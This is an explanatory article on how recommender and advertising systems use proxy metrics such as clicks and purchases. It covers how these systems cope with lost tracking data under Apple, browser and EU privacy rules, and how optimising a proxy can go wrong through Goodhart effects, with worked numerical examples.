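# Proxy metrics in recommender and advertising systems, and what happens to them when behavioural data is lost

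## What a proxy metric is, and the three jobs behavioural data does

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, such as the next video, the posts at the top of a feed or the products on a shop's front page. An ad-targeting system does the same for advertisements. Companies build both with a goal in mind, such as a viewer who is still glad of the service a year later or a sale that would not otherwise have happened. They can rarely observe that goal when the software ranks the items, so they use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is unobserved, rare or slow to appear.

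The most familiar proxies are immediate reactions to an item, such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. The industry calls these engagement. They carry some information about what people value, but as WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* notes, clickbait shows that people also click on things that are not good.

### How a ranker works

Large rankers mostly follow the same loop, and the social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code that shows the steps. When someone opens the For You feed, the software described by X (2026) first gathers candidates. These are recent posts from accounts the person follows, plus posts by strangers that a search component retrieves because they resemble what the person has engaged with before. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the August 2026 version, puts this pool at a few thousand posts. For each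 post, a model makes about sixty predictions, such as how likely the person is to like it, reply to it, share it, mute its author or report it. A formula combines the predictions into one score. The software sorts the posts by score, keeps the top 50 and shows 35, with the other 15 as spares in case some fail a later visibility check. It then logs what the person does, and engineers use the logs to train the next version of the model.

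The combining step is a weighted sum:

$$S(u,i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\hat{p}_k(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the person and $i$ the candidate item. The index $k$ runs over the $K$ behaviours that the model predicts. The term $\hat{p}_k(u,i)$ is the estimated probability that $u$ performs behaviour $k$ after seeing $i$, $w_k$ is the weight the company puts on that behaviour, and $S(u,i)$ is the resulting score. (A few of X's predictions are quantities, such as seconds of viewing, and enter the sum in the same way.)

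*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights that X released on 13 August 2026. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report to the moderators −234. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so the readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so it would have no effect on the score without a very large weight.

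For example, suppose the model gives post A a 4% chance of a like from a reader, a 0.4% chance of a reply, a 0.05% chance of a copied link and a 0.002% chance of a report. Its score is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.005, or about 0.045. Post B has a higher chance of a like (6%), but lower chances of a reply (0.2%) and a copied link (0.02%), and a higher chance of a report (0.006%). It scores about 0.030, so it ranks below A. X then adjusts these scores, for instance by multiplying those of posts from strangers by 0.75.

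The model learns the probabilities from data, but someone sets the weights in a configuration file, based on their judgement about which behaviours matter. Even perfectly accurate predictions could produce a poor feed if the weights favour the wrong behaviours. Companies also revise the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted of an earlier version of the formula. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that by December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72.

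Advertising adds a bid. For the auctions that Meta runs on Facebook and Instagram, Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?* gives the formula roughly as

$$V = b\,\hat{p} + q$$

where $b$ is what the advertiser will pay for a chosen action, $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability that this person takes that action after seeing the ad, $q$ is a score for the quality of the ad, and $V$ is the total value. The ad with the highest $V$ wins the slot. Say a shoe shop bids $40 for a purchase and the model predicts a purchase with probability 0.0005: the product is 2 cents. A games company that bids 50 cents for a click, with a click probability of 0.03, reaches 1.5 cents. At equal quality the shoe ad wins.

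The advertiser picks the action by setting an "optimisation goal", which Meta's *Bidding* documentation describes alongside the bid strategy and the budget. If the shop changes the goal from purchases to clicks, $\hat{p}$ predicts clicks instead, and the same ad goes to different people.

### The shoe shop's proxies, from close to distant

The shoe shop is advertising on a social network. Advertisers call the action they want a conversion, which for the shop is a purchase. But some of the people who see the ad and buy shoes would have bought them anyway. The shop wants to pay for incremental customers, people who would not have bought without the ad.

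Nobody can identify individual incremental customers, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad. An A/B test can estimate how many there are in a group. It assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results; here, one version of the feed includes the shop's ad and the other leaves it out. If 300 of 100,000 people buy in the group with the ad, and 220 of 100,000 buy in the group without it, the ad brought in about 80 incremental customers, whereas a count of buyers who saw the ad would credit it with all 300.

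So even a purchase is a proxy. Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues also argue in *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising* that a system optimized for purchases may simply find the people who were already most likely to buy. A purchase is still a much closer proxy than most of the alternatives.

| Event | How common | How soon it appears | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchase | Rarest, since it needs a first purchase | Weeks to years | The shop |
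| Purchase | Very rare per ad shown | Minutes to weeks | The shop |
| Shoes put in the basket | More common, since many baskets go no further | Minutes to days | The shop |
| Visit to the shop's site | More common again | Seconds to days | The shop |
| Click on the ad | A small share of ads shown | Seconds | The social network |
| Impression (one showing of the ad) | Every time | At once | The social network |

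Purchases are very rare. In about half of the 58 campaigns that Dalessandro and colleagues examined, fewer than one impression in a million led to a purchase, and no campaign had a rate above one in a thousand. Advertisers also have to decide how long to wait for a purchase after an impression. They usually wait seven days, but the window can be anything from an hour to 90 days.

The table's last column matters most for what happens when data is lost. The social network cannot see what happens on the shop's website, so it relies on a pixel, a few lines of code that the shop installs on its own pages, to learn about sales there. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the example of a shoe retailer. When a visitor buys a pair, the pixel fires and sends a record of the purchase to Meta. Behaviour that other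 companies' sites and apps record and send to the ad platform in this way is called offsite data. Every row in the table down to the site visit is offsite. The click is the closest event to a purchase that the platform records itself. If a tracking rule or an opt-out cuts off the pixel, the platform loses the top four rows at once and keeps the bottom two.

The rows are ordered by the number of steps left before the shop gets what it wants, and a row closer to that goal isn't necessarily a better proxy. Visits may even outnumber clicks, because people can reach the site without clicking, by typing in the shop's name a day after seeing the ad. A click may also have little to do with buying. Dalessandro and colleagues propose that a good proxy should be much more frequent than conversions, should already be visible across the ad system, and should plausibly correlate well with purchases. They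 think only data can show whether a given proxy meets the last condition.

### Input, label and measure of success

Suppose that on Monday Ana sees the shop's ad and buys a pair of running shoes, and the pixel sends a record of the purchase to the social network. The network and the shop will use that one record in three ways.

Ana's purchase serves as a label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. It goes into the training set as "saw the ad, bought", alongside many cases of "saw the ad, did not buy". From Tuesday on, it is also an input, part of the data a model uses to predict whether Ana will want running socks. Wernerfelt and colleagues use the language of regression, in which the label is on the left-hand side of the equation and the inputs are on the right. Finally, the purchase counts as a sale in the shop's weekly report, which helps the shop measure success and decide whether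 to continue the campaign.

Any of these jobs can fail while the others carry on, and the damage is different each time.

If the inputs are lost, the model still learns to predict purchases, which is the right target, but its predictions become less precise. Without Ana's history, it has to rely on things like the time of day, her rough location and the page she is reading, so its prediction for her moves towards the average for everyone who shares those traits. The shop ends up showing running shoes to many people who do not run.

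Losing the label is a different problem. If the network still has a rich history for every user but no longer receives the shop's purchases, and so trains its model on ad clicks, the model may become extremely good at finding people who click on shoe ads. Some of them buy shoes, but others click on everything, tap by accident, or enjoy looking at shoes they can't afford. Better inputs would only make the model better at finding clickers. Training on clicks also rewards ads designed to attract them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target.

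If a shop loses only the measure of success, its ads can reach the same people and sell as many shoes as before, but the shop cannot tell. If a third of its buyers have opted out of tracking, their purchases vanish from the report, the campaign seems to have lost a third of its sales, and the owner may cancel an ad that was paying for itself. Researchers have the same problem. Wernerfelt and colleagues could not observe purchases by people who had opted out, or purchases in physical shops, and they warn that this leads them to underestimate how well ads work.

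In practice an opt-out often removes all three at once, because the same record was used for all three jobs. Identifying which loss caused a given harm is still useful, because the remedies differ. A shop that has lost only its measure of success might be able to use a customer survey or its own sales ledger instead, but the ledger will not help the network decide, in a fraction of a second, whether to show Ana the ad.

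The recommender behind X's feed has the same overlap. X's engineers removed every hand-built feature, and the model relies on each person's history of likes, replies and shares as input. The model predicts the same kinds of behaviour, so likes and replies are also its labels.

### Why a distant proxy can beat the goal

The shop should often train on a more distant event, even when it can get a closer one, because close events are scarce.

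Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop has two possible audiences, runners and commuters. For every 100,000 impressions, runners buy 6 pairs on average and commuters buy 4, so runners are the better audience by a wide margin. The shop does not know this, and tests 100,000 impressions on each. Chance alone will often move such small counts by two or three. If the purchases arrive independently, commuters will buy more than runners in about one test in five, and the two will tie in about one in ten.

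If the shop counts clicks instead, it gets an average of 1,000 from runners and 800 from commuters. Those counts vary by around 30 by chance, so the shop will almost always see the gap of 200 and pick the runners. Clicks are a worse proxy for what the shop wants, but they lead it to the right choice more often.

Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Variance is how much an estimate would vary if one repeated the exercise with fresh data. Bias is the error that remains however much data one collects. Purchase counts, used to estimate purchases, have no bias but high variance. Clicks have low variance, and their bias depends on how clickers differ from buyers. If a third audience, sneaker collectors, clicks 1,500 times per 100,000 impressions but buys only one pair, ranking audiences by clicks will consistently put the collectors first. Ten million more impressions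 would not correct that ranking, but they would be enough for purchase counts to put runners first almost every time.

Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, works out when each side wins, for models that are linear in their inputs. Leaving out constants, the error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_g}{\sqrt{n_g}} \quad\text{for a model trained on purchases,}\qquad \|\delta\|_1+\frac{d\,\sigma_c}{\sqrt{n_c}} \quad\text{for one trained on clicks.}$$

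Here $d$ is the number of input features, $n_g$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of training examples for purchases (the goal in Bastani's setting) and clicks (the proxy), and $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_c$ measure how noisy each outcome is. The bias vector $\delta$ contains, for each feature, the gap between its true effect on purchases and its true effect on clicks, and $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of those gaps. Both fractions shrink as data accumulates, but $\|\delta\|_1$ does not change. When clicks are abundant, the click model predicts *purchases* better roughly as long as $\|\delta\|_1$ is smaller than $d\,\sigma_g/\sqrt{n_g}$. This condition is easier to meet when purchases are few or noisy, or when the model has many features.

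These shortages are common. At the purchase rates that Dalessandro and colleagues report as typical, collecting 100 purchases to learn from takes tens or hundreds of millions of impressions. Wernerfelt and colleagues note that Meta advises advertisers against optimising for purchases if they expect fewer than fifty conversions a week, because the model may perform badly when its label is very sparse. A small shoe shop could easily fall below that threshold even with its tracking intact.

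A company with both click and purchase data can train a model on clicks first, then use the few purchases only to estimate the correction, $\delta$. This can work much better than averaging separate click and purchase models, or training one model on all the data with extra weight on purchases. Bastani proves that neither of those methods can improve on the better of the two separate models by more than a constant factor. The two-step method succeeds when clickers and buyers differ in just a few respects, such as how they react to price, because a small sample is enough to estimate a few numbers. A platform that has lost all its purchase data can still train on clicks, but it cannot estimate the correction from its own data.

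## How signals are lost and what systems use instead

The advertising industry uses the term "signal loss" when behavioural data disappears or becomes coarser. A system that used the data as an input, label or measure of success then needs a substitute. Few platforms have lost every purchase record. The gaps usually depend on a customer's phone, browser, country, age and privacy settings, so a network may have a full record of one buyer and nothing on another.

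### What removes the data

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency in April 2021 with version 14.5 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, according to the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. An app must now ask permission before it links a person's activity with data from other companies for advertising. Until the person agrees, the app receives a row of zeros instead of the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets different companies recognise the same device. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of iPhone users in the United States whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%.

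Apple's tracking prompt is about to change in Europe. The German authority found that Apple gave its own apps more favourable consent prompts than other developers' apps, and it closed the case in August 2026 after Apple agreed to changes, Reuters reported in *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. From iOS 27.2, apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania must use a reworded prompt with a plain "Reject" button. Apps anywhere in the EU may also ask again a year after a user refuses, according to Rijo (2026) in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*.

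On the web, the shop's pixel has relied on third-party cookies. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser, and a third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the site's owner. Safari blocks all third-party cookies by default, under the tracking policy of WebKit, the project that builds its engine. Safari also limits how long a shop can recognise its own visitors. WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* announced a seven-day cap on all data that a page's scripts store in the browser. Since 2022, Safari has applied this cap to script-written cookies by deleting them after seven days without user interaction on the site, as Ahava explains in *First-Party Cookies WebKit Revisited*.

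Google also planned for years to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. It dropped the plan in July 2024, and in April 2025 it decided against a new prompt about them, according to the National Law Review's *Google Announces Next Steps for Privacy Sandbox and Tracking Protections in Chrome* (2025). Then it gave up most of Privacy Sandbox, its set of replacements for cookies. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, listed Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting for retirement, citing low adoption. Topics, which gave advertisers a rough list of a user's interests, ran on about 13% of page loads, according to Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. The figure for Protected Audience, which ran ad auctions inside the browser, was 0.22%. In October 2026 Chrome users could still choose whether to allow third-party cookies, as Inferse's *Chrome Introduces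 New Privacy Settings* (2026) notes. Forecasts in research from before 2025 often assume an imminent Chrome ban that never happened.

EU law lets people refuse the collection of much of their behavioural data. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a site needs consent to store or read cookies that its service does not strictly need, and since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has set a high standard for what counts as consent. Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things like someone's interests.

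Other rules protect minors. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing profiling-based ads to users they are reasonably certain are under 18. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (June 2024) and California's SB 976 (September 2024) restrict feeds that rank items using a minor's personal data, unless a parent consents. Technology companies have challenged California's law in court. YouTube stopped personalising ads on children's videos in January 2020, after a settlement with US regulators.

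Some people remove the data themselves. Since August 2023, YouTube has shown no recommended videos on the home page to users who have switched off their watch history and have little earlier history. Every service also has to handle people with little or no history because they are new or have not logged in.

### Substitutes for a personal history

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) describes how Wayfair, a large American online furniture retailer, chooses which products to show visitors. When a first-time visitor searches for dining chairs, Wayfair has no history to use, so it sorts the chairs by their past popularity among all customers. When she clicks on a chair, the product page offers four similar items. These depend on the chair, so anyone else who opened the page would get similar suggestions. If she comes back and Wayfair recognises her, it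 can rank the chairs using what she looked at before.

When a system loses a user's full history, it has several options before falling back on a bestseller list. The best is usually the current session. If Ana visits the shoe shop without logging in and opens two pairs of trail shoes, a model that has learned from other people's visits can predict, without knowing who she is, that she may want a third pair or a waterproof jacket. But a session of three clicks can easily mislead the model. Ana may be shopping for her brother, and a year of her own purchases would have shown that she only runs on roads.

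A system can use context even before a user has clicked on anything. For example, an advertiser can place a running-shoe ad beside an article on marathon training without any data on its readers. Meta did something similar in November 2024, when it offered EU users "less personalised ads", which depend mostly on what the person is viewing in the current session, along with a few details such as age, gender and location.

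The system can also use the content of the items. A language model can read a shoe's title, specifications and reviews and write a short description, such as "cushioned road shoe for beginners, roomy at the toes". Software then turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between items $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$:

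$$\text{sim}(i,j)=\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

This works even for a shoe that went on sale this morning and has no clicks. It needs only one item to start from, such as the shoe on screen. But two shoes can have nearly the same description when one is comfortable and the other falls apart in a month, so the catalogue text may not show a difference that buyers' behaviour would reveal.

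Popularity is what remains when the system has neither a person nor a starting item. Engineers do not even have to write a rule that switches to bestsellers, because many models drift there by themselves as histories get shorter. A simple model of this kind estimates how likely person $u$ is to click on running shoes by blending the person's own record with everybody's:

$$\hat p_u=\frac{n_u\,\bar y_u+m\,\bar y}{n_u+m}$$

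$n_u$ is the number of running-shoe listings the person has seen, $\bar y_u$ is the share of them the person clicked on, $\bar y$ is the average share among all users, and $m$ sets how much weight the average gets. With $m=20$ and an average of 5%, Ana's estimate is 13/60, or about 22%, if her record contains 40 listings and 12 clicks. If Safari has deleted all but the last few days, leaving four listings and one click, the estimate drops to 2/24, or about 8%, although her taste has not changed. With no record, it is the 5% average. Once every visitor has the average estimate for every product, sorting by the estimates ranks products by popularity.

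Korganbekova and Zuber found that Wayfair's own algorithm shifted towards popular products when they retrained it on shortened histories, because it had too little data on what smaller sellers offered.

### One sale through Apple's attribution system

When an ad network loses data on purchases, it can train on ad clicks instead, a swap that Wernerfelt and colleagues tested on Meta's platforms. Its other option is to keep training on purchases, with less information about each one.

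AdAttributionKit, Apple's successor to SKAdNetwork, takes the second approach. It reports app installs that follow an ad, and what the new users do next, without identifying anyone. Apps can use it whether or not a person has agreed to tracking, as Apple's *AdAttributionKit* explains. Suppose the shoe shop has an app, and Ana refused tracking in every app that asked.

On Monday morning she sees the shop's ad in the social network's app. The network has signed the ad cryptographically and given it a source identifier of up to four digits. This number has to encode everything the network will later need to know about the ad, including the campaign, the picture and the intended audience. The phone stores a record of the impression.

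Ana taps the ad, installs the shop's app and opens it. Apple's *Measuring ad performance with AdAttributionKit* gives a limit of 30 days between a tap and an install, or 24 hours if the person only viewed the ad. If she installs later than that, the sale does not count. If she has tapped several ads for the shop, the last one gets the credit, and if she tapped none, the last one she saw gets it. The contribution of the earlier ads is mostly lost, though up to five other networks can receive a notice that their ad qualified but did not get the credit.

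Apple now assigns the install to one of four tiers, which limit how much detail a report can contain. The tier depends on what Apple calls crowd anonymity, since a report on one of three similar installs is easier to trace to a person than a report on one of thousands. According to Linkrunner's *What is Crowd Anonymity?*, Apple considers the crowd sizes of the app that showed the ad and the app it advertised, the country, and the source identifier. Advertisers cannot work out their tier in advance because Apple has never disclosed the thresholds, as AdExchanger's *Meet SKAdNetwork 4.0* points out.

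On Tuesday Ana buys a pair of shoes for $120. The app has to turn this into a whole number from 0 to 63, using the shop's own code. For example, 0 might mean that she only opened the app, and 41 that she made a first purchase of $100 to $150. The number has no room for the exact price, the model of shoe or the rest of her basket.

The first measurement window closes two days after Ana first opened the app, and her phone then holds the report for another 24 to 48 hours, according to Adjust's *How SKAdNetwork 4 works*. The ad network receives the report of the sale on Thursday or Friday, unless the shop closed the window early. The delay makes it harder to match the report to someone who acted at a particular moment.

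What the report contains depends on the tier. The table combines the lists from Linkrunner, Adjust and Branch's *SKAdNetwork Data*.

| Tier | Digits of the source identifier | Ana's purchase in the first report | App that showed the ad | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Nothing | Withheld | None |
| 1 | 2 | Low, medium or high | Withheld | Low, medium or high |
| 2 | 3 | A number from 0 to 63 | Withheld | Low, medium or high |
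| 3 | 4 | A number from 0 to 63 | Included | Low, medium or high |

The later reports cover days 3 to 7 and days 8 to 35. If Ana comes back for socks after two weeks, the network learns at most that a customer's activity was low, medium or high. If she buys a second pair of shoes after two months, no report covers the purchase, so the repeat purchases that the shop cares about most are largely missing from the data.

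Even the most detailed report has no field for Ana's name, account or device, and this is the biggest loss for training. The network has a record that Ana saw the ad and a report that somebody in campaign 4207 spent $100 to $150, but it cannot put the two in the same row of a training set. It can learn which campaigns sell better, but very little about which people within a campaign buy.

The network could get around this by running separate campaigns for runners, commuters and sneaker collectors. However, splitting a campaign leaves a smaller crowd in each part, which can push the reports into a lower tier. A small shop may have to choose between many campaigns and detailed reports on a few. Engineers also have to handle missing values carefully, because in tier 0 a missing value may hide a purchase, and a model that treats it as "did not buy" will underrate small campaigns.

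Mobile Dev Memo's *Unpacking the WWDC AdAttributionKit updates* argues that AdAttributionKit's basic flaw is the random delay in its reports, and that advertisers can work around almost everything else. Ad delivery normally adjusts within hours, but with a lag of three or four days, about half of a week-long sale is over before the network has data on which ads are working.

### Reports from browsers

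If Ana buys through Safari instead, another Apple system applies, and it reports even less data about the sale. WebKit's *Introducing Private Click Measurement, PCM* explains that the ad's link includes a campaign number from 0 to 255, which Safari stores for seven days. If she buys within that time, the shop's page triggers a report containing a number from 0 to 15. Safari sends the report without cookies after a random delay of 24 to 48 hours.

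The two numbers allow 4,096 combinations for any pair of sites. A shop could use the second number for price bands. *Private Click Measurement*, the W3C Privacy Community Group's draft specification, gives the example of a band from $51 to $200. With that band, the shop could not distinguish Ana's $120 shoes from a $60 pair. If she fills a basket and pays later, Safari sends only one report, for whichever event the shop gave the higher priority. When first released, the system could not measure sales to people who saw an ad but did not click it.

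Chrome's Attribution Reporting, one of the technologies Google decided to retire, let an ad network identify the individual click but allowed only eight possible values for what the customer did afterwards, according to Google's *Constraints on Aggregation Reporting data for Attribution Reporting*. To protect customers' privacy, Chrome replaced the real result with a random one for 0.24% of clicks.

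Even such a small noise rate matters, because purchases are rare too. If 100,000 people click and 1% of them buy, the network should receive about 1,000 purchase reports. If nearly all the random answers show a purchase, it will also receive about 240 false ones. Google offered a script to correct the total, which is easy because the noise rate is known. But nobody can tell which reports are false, so nearly a fifth of the "bought" labels in the training data would be wrong. If only 0.1% of those who clicked bought, the false labels would outnumber the true ones.

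### Modelled conversions

Platforms also fill the gaps with estimates, which the industry calls modelled conversions. They train a model on the people whose purchases they can still see, then use it to predict how many of the others bought. Platforms may add these estimates to the recorded sales in a shop's report and use them as labels for the model that chooses who sees the ad.

The trouble is that people who allow tracking may differ from people who refuse. Suppose that 30% of the people who see an ad are trackable and 2% of them buy, while only 1% of the others buy. A model that assumes everyone is alike will estimate a rate of 2%. The true rate is

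$$0.3\times 2\%+0.7\times 1\%=1.3\%$$

For 100,000 people, the report would show 2,000 purchases when there were 1,300. More data would not correct this error, since a million trackable people would still buy at 2%.

A better method gives more weight to trackable people who resemble those who refused. Let $T_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is trackable and 0 otherwise, let $Y_i$ be 1 if the person buys, and let $X_i$ stand for what the platform knows about everyone, such as their activity on its own app. For $N$ people, the reweighted estimate is

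$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}\frac{Y_i}{e(X_i)},\qquad e(x)=P(T=1\mid X=x)$$

The function $e(x)$ is the share of people with traits $x$ who are trackable. If only a quarter of a group is trackable, each purchase by a trackable person in that group counts four times.

The table shows a case where this works. People who refuse tracking buy at the same rate as those who allow it, both among people who often click on shopping ads (3%) and among those who rarely do (0.5%).

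| Group | People | Trackable | Purchases seen | Weight | Estimated purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often click on shopping ads | 32,000 | 18,000 | 540 | 1.78 | 960 |
| Rarely click on them | 68,000 | 12,000 | 60 | 5.67 | 340 |
| Total | 100,000 | 30,000 | 600 | | 1,300 |

The estimate is now right. It is also noisier, since much of it depends on 60 purchases that each count nearly six times.

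The method needs two conditions. Every group must include some trackable people, because no weight can make up for a group with none. And among people with the same traits, the decision to allow tracking must be unrelated to buying:

$$Y\perp T\mid X$$

The second condition is the weak point. Frequent clickers who refuse tracking may be warier of ads in general and buy at 1.5%, half the rate of those who accept. The true total would then be 1,090, but the table and the estimate of 1,300 would not change. The platform cannot find the error in its own data because the purchases that would reveal it are missing.

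Apple's reports could provide a partial check because they do not depend on permission to track. A platform can compare its modelled total with the sales counted in these reports, at least for campaigns large enough to receive that detail. Without some outside check, the shop judges the platform's ads partly by the platform's own predictions.

### Recovering the individual record

A shop can also send the missing purchases by another route instead of estimating them. In server-to-server reporting, such as Meta's Conversions API, the shop's computers send each sale directly to the network's computers. The browser takes no part in this exchange, so blocking cookies doesn't prevent it. Suppose Ana types her email address at the checkout. The shop runs it through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that is hard to reverse, and sends the result with the purchase.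 The network has run its own users' addresses through the same function, so it can look for a match. If Ana gave the network the same address, her purchase can again serve as input, label and measure of success.

The privacy objection is that Ana can see and block a pixel with the right software, but she cannot see what two companies' servers send each other. Hashing hides her email address from outsiders, but the network still learns which of its users bought the shoes. A 2021 version of Apple's *User Privacy and Data Use* barred developers from using a hashed email address to track someone who had refused permission. The rule did not cover data that a company collected separately from its app. So if Ana refused in the shop's app and later bought from its website, Apple's rule would not have stopped the shop from sending that purchase to the network, although consent law might have.

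Returning visitors are harder to recognise when they don't log in. Korganbekova and Zuber propose that Wayfair use an unknown device's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and detailed browsing behaviour to predict which known customer is using it. Wayfair would then rank products using that customer's history. In their simulations, this makes up for much of the harm from lost histories.

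A stripped-down version of the idea uses Bayes' rule. For a customer $k$, an IP address $a$ and browsing behaviour $b$,

$$P(k\mid a,b)\propto P(k\mid a)\,P(b\mid k)$$

Ana and Ben share a flat, and an unknown phone connects to an online shop from there. From the address alone, the shop gives each of them a 45% chance of being the visitor and leaves 10% for a guest. The visitor then looks at running shoes, which Ana does in 30% of her visits, and Ben and guests each do in 5% of theirs. Multiplying each person's two percentages and rescaling the results to total 100% gives Ana 83%, Ben 14% and a guest 3%, so the shop shows the visitor Ana's recommendations.

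About one time in six, somebody else will see them. This hardly matters for running shoes, but it does if Ana has been looking at cots and has not told anyone that she is pregnant. The more basic objection is the lack of consent. A person who clears her history, or uses a browser that does it for her, has reason to think that the shop will treat her as a stranger, and nobody has asked her for permission to identify her. Apple bans a related practice, fingerprinting, in which software identifies a device from details such as its settings, location and network connection, and it can reject apps that do this. The ban covers developers' apps, so it does not settle what a retailer may do on its own website. A retailer that recognises its own customers is also less intrusive than a network that follows them across thousands of sites.

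### Why the damage is hard to see

Suppose the shoe shop used to record 300 sales from a campaign, but records only 90 after a change in tracking. The ads may work as well as before, with the shop seeing only 30% of the sales. Or targeting may have become worse, so that real sales have dropped to 200 and the shop sees 45% of them. Both explanations produce the same report, and the shop can't tell which is right without data on the missing purchases.

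A/B tests are less useful when purchase data is lost. In the earlier example, 300 people bought with the ad and 220 without it, a gap of about three and a half times the typical chance variation. If the shop can see only 30% of buyers in each group, the counts fall to 90 and 66. The difference of 24 is less than twice the typical chance variation, so the shop can no longer be confident that the ad worked. Detecting a one-third drop in an ad's effectiveness would be even harder. The network still records every click, so the click rate is the only measure with complete data. It will probably improve if the network starts training on clicks.

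## Why optimising a proxy can miss or harm the goal

When an ad network raises its click rate by training on clicks, the shop's sales may rise, stay flat or fall. The outcome depends on how clicks relate to sales and on how optimising for clicks changes that relationship.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. The American social scientist Donald Campbell arguably made the point before Goodhart. Campbell's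 law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In the first, which they call regressional, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that happened to raise those scores. If the network tests 1,000 versions of an ad and keeps the one with the best click rate, part of that version's lead is due to chance, so it will probably do less well next week. Any proxy that isn't exact has this problem.

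In the extremal case, the proxy tracks the goal only within the range where people have observed both. Among videos of five to twenty minutes, longer viewing may well go with more enjoyment. But a recommender that maximises viewing time can promote ten-hour recordings of rain, which people leave on while they sleep. The engineers may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that was always curved, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point.

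Causal Goodhart effects come from a company's own interventions, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms. A company can act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. For example, low prices bring a shop both clicks and sales. If the shop prices every shoe equally low, both may rise, but clicks predict less accurately which shoes will sell, because price differences no longer affect both. A company can also act on a step between the goal and the proxy. Satisfied users return to an app, and returning users open more pages, so page views reflect satisfaction until the company starts sending notifications that bring users back whether or not they are satisfied. Finally, a company can change the proxy directly, for instance by making videos play automatically and counting each one as a view.

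Adversarial effects come from other people's responses to the metric. Once sellers know that a platform ranks by clicks, some will write misleading headlines or buy fake clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the company itself created the incentive, for example by paying creators per view. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

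### Picking the best of 1,000 items

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let $V$ be an item's value for the goal, with a normal distribution scaled so that the average item has a value of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The recommender cannot observe $V$. It has only the proxy

$$P=V+sZ$$

where $Z$ is standard normal noise, independent of $V$, and $s$ sets the size of the noise. It scores 1,000 items and shows the one with the highest $P$.

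The proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winner's expected proxy score is

$$E[P^*]\approx 3.24\sqrt{1+s^2}$$

Only part of that score reflects the goal. When two variables are jointly normal, the average of one given the other is a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the variable we know. Here the covariance is 1 and the variance is $1+s^2$, so

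$$E[V\mid P=p]=\frac{p}{1+s^2},\qquad E[V^*]\approx\frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

| Noise $s$ | Correlation of proxy and goal | Winner's proxy score | Winner's goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 13.36 | 0.79 |

If a loss of data raises $s$ from 0.5 to 2, the apparent gain doubles from 3.6 to 7.2, while the real gain halves from 2.9 to 1.4. A manager who had only the proxy scores would conclude that the recommender had improved greatly. Searching more candidates is a poor remedy, because with $s=2$ the system would need more than ten billion of them to find an item as good as the one it used to find among 1,000.

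When data disappears, the apparent gain rises if the company treats noisy scores as accurate. It doesn't rise if the model is well calibrated, because losing inputs moves the model's predictions closer to the average, as happened to Ana's estimate when Safari deleted her history. The real gain shrinks in both cases, because it equals 3.24 times the correlation between the proxy and the goal, and that correlation falls.

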